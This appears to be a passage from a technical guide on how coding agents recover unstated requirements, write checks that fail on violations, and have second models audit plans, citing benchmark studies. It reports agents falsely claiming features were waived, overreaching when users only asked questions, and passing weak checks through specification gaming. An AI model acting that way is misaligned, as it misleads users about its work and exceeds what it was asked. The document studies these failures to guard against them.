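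Users often leave out requirements. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators read 100 real sessions between developers and coding agents and found that in 56% of them, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions, the agent could have inferred 52% from what it already had, including errors and results from its own work. It would have had to ask about the rest or wait for the user to state them.

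### Where unstated requirements come from

Each of these examples for the database request has a different source:

- **The user's situation.** Staff will go on editing customer details in the old database until Friday, so a later run of the script has to carry over their changes. A script that did nothing the second time would still satisfy C7 (create no duplicates on a second run). Neither database records the staff's plans, so the agent has to ask.
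- **The conventions of the existing system.** The other tables in the new database store dates as year-month-day, while the old database uses day/month/year. Copying the dates unchanged violates no clause, but programs that expect the new format may misread them. The agent can discover this by looking at the other tables.
- **A logical consequence of the stated clauses.** The user wants to be able to run the script, so the agent has to hand it over, with a login that works for the user. No clause lists the script as something to deliver, but the agent can work this out from the request alone.

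Sometimes even the user doesn't know about a requirement. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an online checkout keeps timing out and the shop's owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the reply got lost, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. Liu and colleagues call the retry a *stated* requirement and charging each order exactly once a *true* requirement. The agent's *inferred* requirements are its current estimate of the true ones.

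### SWE-RPG

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents recover unstated requirements. Its 163 tasks, 113 bug fixes and 50 new features, come from 31 Python and Java code repositories. The agent receives the original request and the code as it stood before the developers made the change, and it can't ask anyone for help. The agent solves a task if its code passes the tests for the change without breaking any test that passed before.

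In one request, a user reports that OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool, strips spaces from the ends of values in tab-separated files even when trimming is turned off. The request doesn't state what should happen to comma-separated files. According to the reference requirements, the agent must not change how OpenRefine handles them.

The researchers interviewed ten experienced engineers to decide what such references should cover, asking what information they need before coding and which omissions most often cause mistakes. GPT-5.4 then compared each request with the developers' finished change and wrote questions and answers about anything the change depended on that the request left unclear. Another agent checked each answer against the code, and two of the researchers reviewed them all. The average task has 4.5 of these unstated points.

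GPT-5.4 also derived a reference plan from each code change. To test a plan step, a coding agent followed it, and an evaluator compared the result with the matching part of the developers' code. If the two weren't equivalent, another agent revised the step. This test is much stricter than judging whether a plan looks plausible, because each step must be detailed enough for an agent to reproduce the change.

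Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six models each, twice per task. On average, the agents solved 31.5% of the tasks. The best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, solved 49.7%. For each failed run, GPT-5.6 Sol compared the agent's working record with the references and identified the stage where the agent first went wrong. Depending on the configuration, that stage was requirements in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, planning in 5.5% to 17.8%, and writing code in 7.4% to 37.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's choice of stage matched the human consensus in 46 of 50 sampled failures.

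Attributing each failure to its earliest stage may somewhat overstate how decisive requirements are. If an agent misses a requirement and then writes faulty code, the run counts only as a requirement failure, even though it might still have failed had the agent been given the requirement.

The same model also judged how much of each reference plan appeared in the agent's record. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

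| Agent | Where to edit | How to make the change | Constraints and validation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% | 33.0% |

All three agents were better at finding where to make a change than at working out what constraints it had to meet and how to check it. OpenCode had the lowest coverage but solved slightly more tasks than the others. It may write down less of what it has worked out, in which case its low coverage reflects incomplete records as much as gaps in understanding.

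The judge agreed with people on 96% of 50 coverage decisions. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and the overall rate doesn't show whether the judge was less reliable on constraints than on file locations.

These figures don't measure how often agents drop stated clauses. By design, the references include requirements that the request omits, so an agent could address every stated clause and still have low coverage. GPT-5.4 derived the references from the finished code, so some may also record a choice the developers happened to make.

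### Evidence that agents overlook

SWE-RPG doesn't show whether an agent could have discovered everything it missed. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks with five requirements each. The first instruction covers at most two, and the agent can find all the others in the code or records or by running experiments. Eight leading models completed 61% to 83% of these tasks when the instruction contained all the requirements. With the partial instruction, their success rates on the first submission fell by 53 to 67 percentage points.

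Making the agent plan first didn't help. Of the three models that Liu and colleagues tested this way, one completed as many tasks as it had without planning first, and the other two completed two or three fewer. The planning agent often stopped exploring too early, and the agent then carried out an incomplete plan.

The researchers also examined 100 failed runs. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own and kept using its own rule across submissions. In another 21, a test that the agent ran printed the violation, but the agent never fixed it. An agent therefore has to both find the evidence and turn it into a requirement that its plan and checks cover.

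### Recording inferred requirements

An inferred requirement should have its own row in the matrix, marked as inferred so that nobody mistakes it for the user's words. The row should give the evidence and show whether the user has confirmed the requirement or the agent is assuming it:

| | Inferred requirement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | A later run carries over changes made since the first | The user's answer to "Will staff keep editing the old database?" | Confirmed |
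| U2 | Store dates as year-month-day | Date columns in the new database's other tables | Assumption |
| U3 | Give the user the script and a working way to run it | "I must be able to run the script twice" (C7) | Assumption |

Once the user confirms U1, the agent should treat it like any other clause and record the user's answer as its quotation. The agent can act on U2 and U3 without waiting, but it should list them in its final report so that the user can object.

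The evidence should be specific enough for someone else to look up. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a model reconstruct detailed requirements for 341 software tasks. For each requirement, the model had to name the document, test or piece of code it came from and record the specific evidence. This helped to keep out invented details and let human reviewers check each requirement against its source. Real evidence can still support a wrong inference. For example, the other tables might use a date format that the business is about to abandon.

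The forward coverage figure should also exclude inferred rows until the user confirms them. Otherwise the agent could raise its coverage by inferring requirements that its plan already meets.

### Whether agents ask the right questions

An agent can confirm U1 only if it thinks to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tests this with 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files. It can ask unlimited questions of a simulated client, a model given the full requirements and told to answer only what the agent asks. When the agent decides it has enough information, it builds the software without further help. It passes only if the software passes every acceptance test.

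Li and colleagues ran two of their nine models under three conditions:

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped, but it recovered only about half to three-fifths of the performance lost to missing requirements. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

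Agents seem to miss hidden requirements mainly because they never ask about them. When the agent stopped asking questions, the client had fully disclosed, on average, only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. These averages exclude unusually short or long conversations. Misunderstanding was less common. When Li and colleagues later quizzed the agents on requirements that the client had fully disclosed, 2.8% to 6.4% of the answers were wrong and another 2.4% to 14.9% were incomplete.

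Agents may ask even less in ordinary use, because SWE-Clar instructed them to clarify missing details. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) left the decision to ask more to the agent. It removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task and gave the agent a tool for asking about them. On the software tasks, four models resolved 24% to 36% of the gaps. They solved 1% to 9% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 67% to 85% when they had all the information.

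The timing of questions matters too. When Li and colleagues let agents alternate between asking questions and coding, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while clarifying the inputs stays useful until about halfway. After that point, asking any question was worse than never asking.

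But an agent that asks questions before looking at the data will miss many of the gaps. On database tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. For the customer records, the agent should therefore inspect both databases and ask its questions before writing the script.

### The cost of asking too much

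Questions take up the user's time, and many achieve little. In the experiments by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, only 20% to 33% of questions clarified at least one reference requirement, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share but wrote the requirements documents that best matched the references, though it also simulated the user, which may have helped. When the simulated user was vague, GPT-5.6 Sol typically asked questions for 14 or 15 rounds, but only 8% of its questions clarified anything. An agent in that position would probably do better to record an assumption and move on.

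Some benchmarks now penalize unnecessary questions. Trinh and colleagues use a score that combines the share of gaps resolved with the share of questions that were relevant, so an agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%. *ClarEval* (2026) penalizes redundant questions, on the view that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. *CONTRA* (2026) goes further and looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does.

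That test also works well for the database request, provided the agent can't find the answer itself. The agent should ask whether staff will keep editing the old database, because the answer determines whether a second run has to update existing records. It shouldn't ask about the date format, because the other tables show it.

### Requirements that nobody has

An agent can also infer too much. Suppose it finds some customers listed twice in the old database, decides that the user must want a clean list, and plans to merge the duplicate records. That would violate C2 (include every record). Backward tracing would normally expose the merging step because it links to no clause in the request. But if the agent adds an inferred row, "the customer list contains no duplicates", the step can link to that row and look justified. A reviewer should therefore look closely at any step that links only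 to an unconfirmed inference. If the step would be hard to undo, the agent should wait for the user's answer.

Agents sometimes infer a task when the user has only asked a question. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a model continue as the user. In one scenario, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 treated such questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested. Serious overreach was uncommon, though. Across the study's three scenarios, the models' average scores were between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is least concerning.

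Stating the limits of a task helps to prevent this. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026) tested Claude Code on harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorized to do. It went beyond the task in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. A user can't list every limit, so the agent still needs a rule for details that the request leaves open. The coding instructions in SWE-Clar contain a sensible one, which tells the agent to choose a reasonable implementation that fits the known requirements and not to "invent additional mandatory rules".

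## Checks that would fail if the clause were violated

A discriminating check fails whenever the work violates its clause. A full matrix shows that the request is finished only if every clause has such a check. An agent can easily run a check named after a clause without meeting this standard. For example, a test called "keeps closed accounts" would pass with every closed account missing if it only confirmed that the new table contains some rows.

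K1 (the script exits without an error) and K2 (the number of rows inserted equals the number prepared) can both pass when the script violates the request. Suppose the old database holds 1,000 customers. Of these, 200 have closed accounts, and 30 of the 800 active customers have phone numbers that the script can't convert. S1 reads only the 800 active customers, S2 discards the 30, and S3 inserts the other 770. Both checks pass because the script exits normally and inserts all 770 rows it prepared. But 230 customers are missing (C2), including the 30 whose phone numbers the agent should have kept (C5), and no report lists those numbers (C6). If the new table accepts repeated customer numbers, a second run inserts the same 770 customers again (C7), and both checks still pass.

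K2 can't detect the missing customers because it starts counting after S1 and S2 have dropped them. A check for C2 has to start from the old database.

A check that always fails would fail when the clause is violated, so a useful check must also pass when the work satisfies the clause. *Spec-Harness* (2026), which evaluates formal conditions on a program's output, scores these two properties separately, because a condition that is always true accepts every correct output but catches no faulty ones. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) measures how complete a set of conditions is by how many faulty programs the set distinguishes from correct ones.

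### Better checks for the database request

Each check below comes with a violation that should make it fail:

| Clause | Check | Deliberate violation |
|---|---|---|
| C1 Copy the records | At the address the user gave, compare every field except the phone number with the old database | Send the records to a test copy |
| C2 Every record | Compare the customer numbers in the two databases | Delete one closed account from the new database |
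| C3 Old database unchanged | Fingerprint the old database before and after the job | Add a "copied" mark to one old record |
| C4 International format | Convert sample numbers whose correct forms someone worked out beforehand | Put +1 before every number |
| C5 Keep unconvertible numbers | Compare the old and new text of each sample number that can't be converted | Blank one of them |
| C6 List those numbers | Find every number in the new database that isn't in international format, and compare with the report | Remove one entry from the report |
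| C7 No duplicates on a second run | Run the script twice and fingerprint the new database after each run | Make the script insert every row without looking for an existing one |
| C8 Counts from both databases | Count both again and compare with the reported figures | Report the new database's count for both sides |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. The agent should try the violations on copies of the databases. It should run the C7 check on a copy too, because a faulty script would otherwise create the duplicates it is meant to prevent.

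Comparing customer numbers is better than comparing totals for C2, because one missing customer and one duplicate leave the total unchanged. The samples for C4 and C5 should include awkward numbers that can be converted. Otherwise, a script could pass by listing every number with brackets in the report instead of converting it.

The C3 check misses a change that the agent makes and then undoes, and it raises a false alarm if staff edit the old database during the job. A log of the commands sent from the agent's login would avoid both problems. Either way, someone has to set up the check before the agent starts, since nobody can take the first fingerprint afterwards.

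### Breaking the clause on purpose

You can test whether a check discriminates by taking a result that passes it, changing the result to violate the clause, and running the check again. The check should now fail because of the violation. A failure caused by an expired password, for example, doesn't show that the check can detect the violation. K2 doesn't discriminate, because deleting a closed account from the new database doesn't change either of the two numbers it compares.

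Programmers call the general technique mutation testing. They make a small change to working code, such as turning a "<" into a ">", and see whether any test fails on the altered version, called a mutant. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) considers mutation testing especially important when one agent writes both the code and the tests. It also warns that some mutants still produce the expected output, so a test that passes on one isn't necessarily weak. For instance, reading the customers in a different order changes the script but violates no clause. Changing the code specifically to violate a clause mostly avoids this problem.

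The violation also needs to be specific. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes test-writing tasks in which an agent's tests must pass on working code and fail when a stub that does nothing replaces the code under test. K2 would meet both requirements. If a stub replaced S3, the script would insert no rows and K2 would correctly fail, but K2 still can't detect a missing closed account. *SWE Atlas* therefore also has a model grade the tests against a list of behaviours they should cover, and agents pass this less often than the stub test.

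*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used more specific violations. The researchers wrote a detailed specification for each of 165 open-source applications and made an average of 74 mutants per application, with each mutant designed to violate a single requirement. Agents wrote tests from the specification alone. The researchers measured how many tests were valid, meaning that they passed on the correct application, and how many mutants the valid tests caught. They also had the agents build the applications from the same specifications.

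| Model | Valid tests | Mutants caught | Reference tests passed by the model's own software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

Even the best agent's tests missed nearly half of the violations. The agents seem to have understood the specifications, since most of their tests were valid and the stronger models' software was mostly correct. Also giving them the working application didn't improve the tests. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in test design, because the agents often wrote too few tests and left out the inputs that would expose a violation. For example, one command had to accept several file paths, and a mutant ignored the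 second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one path, so its test passed despite the violation.

These specifications have a median length of about 5,600 words. Longer ones tended to have weaker tests, so agents may do better on a one-paragraph request. Human programmers also write weak tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), tests by people caught 57% of mutants, compared with 75% for Claude, 65% for Cursor and 55% for Codex. The two studies used different mutants, so their percentages aren't comparable, but a person's tests wouldn't necessarily be better than an agent's.

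### Where the evidence is

For most clauses of the database request, a check can inspect the finished databases and the report, though C7 also needs a second run. A prohibition such as C3, or an instruction about how to work, may need a record of the agent's actions. That record should be a log kept by the wrapper or the database, because the agent's summary is unverified. Some qualities, such as a report's readability, need human judgement, so the matrix should leave those rows open for the user.

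An agent can succeed at a task without leaving evidence of whether it followed many of its instructions. Tan and colleagues measured this for agent skills, which are reusable instruction files for a type of work, such as editing spreadsheets. A model proposed constraints from each skill in the form "When X, the agent shall Y", and people corrected them. One constraint requires the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet.

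A second model then read the record of each run and labeled each constraint "not covered" if its condition never arose, "pass" if it did and the agent complied, and "fail" if it did and the agent didn't comply. An agent's final statement that it had complied didn't count, unless the constraint was about the statement itself. On a sample of 359 labels, the model's judgments matched people's 88.58% of the time on whether a constraint was covered and 81.89% on the exact label.

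The study included 87 tasks, 202 skills and 4,283 constraints. Depending on the agent and model, the runs covered only 38.66% to 45.51% of the constraints on average, so they provided no evidence about more than half of them. This isn't a failure by the agents, since a spreadsheet skill contains many instructions that a given task doesn't need. The configuration that completed the fewest tasks (32.95%) had higher coverage than the one that completed the most (53.26%).

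In successful runs, agents complied with 73.3% of the constraints that applied, compared with 69.5% in unsuccessful runs. Task success was therefore a weak indicator of compliance, though some of the recorded violations may be labeling errors.

C5 could go untested in the same way. If every phone number in a trial run can be converted, the run doesn't test how the script handles entries it can't convert, so the correct label is "not covered". The trial data should therefore include at least one entry like "ask for Jim, ext. 4".

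### When every part passes its own check

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriMAP, a system in which the planner writes the checks. The planner divides a task into subtasks and writes one or more verification functions for each, either as Python code or as instructions for a model to judge the output. A cheaper model does each subtask without receiving the original request. If any function rejects the output, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to three attempts by default. If every attempt fails, the planner writes a new plan.

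The main experiment used GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini for the subtasks:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone, correct | VeriMAP, correct | VeriMAP, wrong but passed its checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions across several articles) | 68.40% | 78.20% | 21.24% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.24% | 93.92% | 2.14% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.49% | 40.54% | 22.97% |
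| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.80% | 93.60% | 6.40% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.80% | 41.20% | 55.40% |

VeriMAP did better on all five, though by only 0.4 points on Olympiads. (The paper highlights a 9.8-point gain there, but that used a different planner, o3.) Writing checks for each subtask also helped. When a general-purpose model was the verifier instead, wrong work passed in 71.62% of the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks. VeriMAP's checks were stricter, but they rejected correct work in 21.62% of those tasks.

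The last column appears to give shares of all tasks, because on GSM8K it and the share of correct answers add up to exactly 100%. If so, VeriMAP's checks passed every wrong final answer on GSM8K and about 94% of those on Olympiads. These figures make the checks look worse than they are, because VeriMAP retries work that it rejects and the remaining errors are mostly ones its checks can't detect. But a user sees only the final answer, and on these mathematics problems a pass was little evidence that the answer was right.

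One Olympiads problem shows how a check can be too local. The task was to find a value of x that never solves the equation

> (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

for any real a. One step rearranged the equation to isolate a, and the next looked for values of x that made the denominator zero. It found 2 and −2, and its checks passed. But −2 solves the original equation whatever a is. VeriMAP caught the error one step later, because a verification function put both candidates back into the original equation.

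The database plan can fail in the same way. Suppose the check for S2 is that every row it outputs has a phone number in international format, and the check for S3 is K2. Both checks pass, but 30 active customers are missing because S2 satisfied its check by discarding them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies heavily on the planner. If the planner drops a clause, the models doing the subtasks can't recover it, because they never receive the request. At least one check per clause should therefore compare the finished work with the request itself.

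### How far formal checking reaches

Testing tries some of the possible violations, while formal checking can sometimes rule out all of them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, apply it to optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest mix of products within certain limits. A language model turns the written problem into a mathematical model and a program. An SMT solver, which decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, then checks both against the requirements. For each requirement, it looks for values that make this true:

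> Φ ∧ g ∧ ¬ψ

Φ stands for everything the model or program demands, g for the condition under which the requirement applies, and ψ for what it requires. The solver looks for values that satisfy Φ and g but violate ψ. If no such values exist, every solution that the model allows satisfies the requirement, and the solver certifies it. If some do exist, they are a counterexample that refutes the requirement. The result is undecided if the system can't translate the requirement, can't match up the variables, or runs out of time.

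In one audit, Zhang and colleagues checked 654 pairs of models and programs against 4,614 formal requirements, or about seven per pair:

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully certified | 293 | 44.8% |
| Refuted by a requirement explicit in the problem | 54 | 8.3% |
| Refuted only by symmetry requirements | 75 | 11.5% |
| Undecided | 232 | 35.5% |

The symmetry requirements come from conventions in the reference solutions. For example, if two lorries are identical, a reference solution may require the first to carry at least as much as the second, to avoid considering the same plan twice. A user who never asked for this rule loses nothing if the program ignores it, so only the 54 explicit refutations clearly show a broken requirement. The 232 undecided pairs should count as unchecked, although they are easy to leave out of a summary.

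A certificate also covers only the formal requirements. The researchers say that it doesn't independently recover what the problem's author intended. One problem about tour packages set minimum quality levels, but the generated model and program both omitted them. Both gave the answer of buying no packages, at a cost of zero, when the cheapest plan that met the quality levels cost 16,300. Comparing the model with the program couldn't reveal the omission, and comparing an agent's plan with its own checks likewise can't reveal a clause missing from both.

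Correct final answers can hide violations too. In another problem, the model required at least as many planes as boats, and the program required the reverse. Both gave the correct answer of 623 because the best plan used only trains. The researchers also deliberately edited thousands of models and compared the best values before and after. This comparison missed 43.8% of the edits that the solver had proved to change the problem, and 53.5% of those that deleted a constraint, which is the closest match to dropping a clause.

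Translation is the weak point in other studies too. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 turn written plans and their goals into formal models, which a program then checked. Excluding the 6.87% of cases that gave no usable result, the verdicts were correct 95.89% of the time. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was correct 99.59% of the time. Some of the formal models passed without fully reflecting what the plan meant. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote conditions so weak that the proof succeeded even though they allowed wrong results. Ordinary tests with known answers exposed the problem.

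For the database request, formal methods could help with a narrow part such as C7, if someone wrote down exactly how the script and database behave. They can't be used to decide what "customer records" includes.

### When the agent writes both the work and the checks

Suppose an agent compares customer numbers for C2, but gets the list of old customers by reusing the query from S1. Both lists then contain only active customers, and the check passes. The check should use a separate query, preferably one written from the clause before the script exists.

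Weak checks also make specification gaming more likely. If the check for C6 only tests whether a report file exists, an empty file passes. If the check for C4 only tests for a plus sign, the agent can pass by adding a plus sign to every number. An agent that keeps revising its work until the checks pass may arrive at such a solution without intending to deceive anyone. Goal-Autopilot's gates are vulnerable to the same problem.

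One defence is to have another agent try to cheat. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix software and prove the fix correct, argues that a specification establishes "almost nothing" if it only accepts its own reference solution. Its attackers therefore try to write programs that satisfy the specification while doing something the task forbids. They submitted twenty such programs against one specification, for deleting a database record. An earlier audit had found two wrong programs that passed, and both read information the database store kept about past deletions. The researchers rewrote the specification so that the program had no access to that information, rather than banning each trick.

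The same approach works for the customer records. The user, or a separate program, can save the list of old customer numbers before the job starts and keep it where the agent can't change it. The check for C2 then compares the new database with that list, so the agent can't pass by changing the query or editing the old database.

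## Having a second model audit the trace

In a clause audit, an auditor, usually a second language model, starts again from the user's words and decides whether the clause list is complete and whether each link is valid. The agent that wrote the plan is a poor choice of auditor because it may repeat its own misreading.

### The procedure

1. Give the auditor the user's original request in full, plus any answers the user has given since. Leave out the agent's summary and its clause list.
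2. Have the auditor list the clauses, quoting the words behind each one, before it sees the plan.
3. Compare this list with the agent's, and settle each difference by rereading the request.
4. Show the auditor the plan. For each clause it gives a verdict, such as "faithful", "weakened", "dropped" or "cannot tell", and quotes the words of the request and the plan that support it.
5. Have an ordinary program confirm that the quoted words exist.
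6. Return the findings to the agent, which repairs the plan or disputes a finding with a quotation of its own. The user settles anything that depends on what they meant.
7. Audit the repaired plan in a new session.

The order matters most when the agent's list omits a clause. Suppose the agent left out C6 (list the phone numbers that can't be converted). An auditor given the other seven clauses would probably look for seven answers. An auditor that works from the request may list C6 itself, and comparing the two lists then shows which sentence to check. The lists will also differ for harmless reasons, for instance if one gives closed accounts their own row, so matching clauses by their quoted words is better than comparing the number of clauses. Listing first is a precaution whose benefit hasn't been established. In WAR-CRAFT it led to slightly worse recommendations, though that score didn't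 measure omissions.

For the flawed database plan, part of the audit might look like this:

| Clause | Words in the request | Words in the plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | "Keep every record, including closed accounts" | "Read the active customers" (S1) | Weakened |
| C3 | "Don't change the old database" | "Add an index on the email column" (S4) | Cannot tell |
| C5 | "where one can't be converted, leave it as it is" | "skip any row where the conversion fails" (S2) | Contradicted |
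| C6 | "list it in a report" | None; S5 prints a count but no list | Dropped |

S4 presumably refers to the new database but doesn't name it, and an index on the old one would violate C3. An auditor limited to yes or no would guess, and the ambiguity would go unnoticed. A "cannot tell" verdict makes the agent name the database. Because an auditor could also use that verdict to avoid work, the auditor should state what information it would need to decide. For a "dropped" verdict, the plan contains no matching text to quote, so the auditor should name the closest step and explain why it doesn't satisfy the clause.

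### Auditing the plan, the checks or the finished work

A plan audit needs only two short texts, but it can't show that the agent will follow the plan. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code rewrite ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. The plan for `less`, which displays long text files a screen at a time, correctly included a scrolling mechanism that several documented options needed. The agent never built the mechanism, so the program accepted those options and ignored them.

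When the audit covers the checks, the auditor has to decide whether each check would fail if the feature didn't work. Some of the tests for `less` confirmed only that the program accepted an option. Eleven options had no effect, yet the program passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests. Shafique and colleagues suggest a separate review that sorts tests by how strongly they exercise a feature, so nobody mistakes a weak test for evidence that the feature works.

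An audit of the finished work takes more work than an audit of the trace, because the auditor has to run things as well as read them. For the customer records, it would need read-only access to both databases. In the Linux study, the auditor read the code, ran the program on inputs of its choice, and compared the results with the manual and a checklist of documented features. It could accept the program, send it back for repair, or refer an ambiguity in the manual to a person. The agents that wrote the code sometimes claimed that someone had waived a feature when nobody had, so an auditor should ask for evidence of a waiver just as it does for a link.

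### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor is useful only if its mistakes differ from the agent's. The easiest way to encourage this is to start the auditor in a new session without the agent's reasoning, so that it doesn't adopt the same premises. If both are the same model, however, they share the same training, so the auditor may still make the same assumption when it reads the same sentence.

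Using a model from another company should help with that. Calboreanu (2026, *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*) planted five inconsistencies in a small invented specification and had models from four companies audit it three times each. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found all five every time. Claude Opus 4.8 missed one in one run, and Grok 4.3 missed a different one in all three. Calboreanu concludes that the results are evidence against models sharing blind spots, at least on this specification.

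That is weak evidence, because the models found nearly everything, so their misses had little chance to overlap. The defects were also planted, and an author and an auditor from the same model family seem most likely to fail together when the defect comes from a model's own misreading. Grok's result is still a good argument for using a second model, since a fourth Grok run would probably have missed the defect too.

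Giving the auditor different information may matter more than using a different model. In the Linux study, agents wrote a version of Make, a program that builds other software from written instructions. It passed all of the agents' tests and more than 20 audits, but when Shafique and colleagues used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, they found that it could build little beyond a simple C program. The missing features took about another week to implement and debug. The agents had written the code and most of the tests from the same manual that the auditors used, so more rounds of reading couldn't replace trying the program on real software. For the customer records, the equivalent would be to connect a copy of the billing software to the new database.

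### False findings and missed violations

An auditor can report a violation that doesn't exist or overlook one that does. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both errors on short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one. Five models had to say whether the code met the written requirement, without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and corrected code whenever the answer was no. The table shows how often each model rejected *correct* code from two collections of tasks, HumanEval and MBPP:

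| Model | HumanEval: yes or no | HumanEval: explain | HumanEval: explain and fix | MBPP: yes or no | MBPP: explain | MBPP: explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
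| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Every model rejected more correct code when it also had to supply a fix than when it only had to answer yes or no. Asking for an explanation without a fix made GPT-4o and Llama much harsher but Mistral more lenient. The models accepted faulty code far less often than they rejected correct code. They accepted at most 17.1% of faulty code on these two collections, although Mistral accepted up to 40% on a third collection.

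These models are now old and the tasks were small, so the exact rates probably don't apply to a current auditor. The effect of asking for a fix is still a reason to leave repairs to the agent, as the procedure above does. But the procedure also asks the auditor to justify its verdicts, which made two of these models worse, so the kind of justification may matter. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims that the logic was wrong, often without a checkable example, and another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. They recommend that reviewers cite the exact clause violated and give an input and output that demonstrate the problem, but they didn't test this advice.

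Even a correct finding can have a misleading explanation. When GPT-4o rightly rejected faulty HumanEval code, it described the symptom correctly in 98.2% of cases but identified the type of fault in only 59.1%. An agent that receives a finding should therefore work out the cause itself before repairing anything.

Other experiments found more missed violations. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge Java and Python functions against written descriptions, then ran tests to check the judgements. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it accepted half of the wrong functions. Those functions were all failed attempts by models, while Jin and Chen mostly used correct solutions with a fault inserted. A model's mistakes may look more convincing to another model than inserted faults do, and they are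 also closer to what an auditor of an agent's work has to catch.

Models can do badly at reviewing requirements too. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked models to review 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station, using standard quality criteria for systems engineering. Across 100 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found a median of 33% of the problems that experts had identified. It never noticed an unnecessary requirement. It also missed a median of 89% of the cases where a requirement didn't accurately represent the need behind it.

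Shefa and colleagues judged the quality of the requirements, not whether a plan covered them, so these rates don't measure how well a model would find dropped clauses. They are more relevant to the clause list, where the auditor has to notice a clause that misstates the request. That should be easier than the task in the experiment, because the user's words are beside the clause, while there the models had to infer the underlying need from a general description of the project.

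### How many of the findings are real

Suppose a request has 20 clauses and the plan has lost 2 of them. The auditor detects 80% of lost clauses and wrongly reports 20% of the clauses that are fine. On average, one audit would produce:

> True findings: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6
>
> False findings: 18 × 0.2 = 3.6
>
> Share of findings that are real: 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 3.6) ≈ 31%

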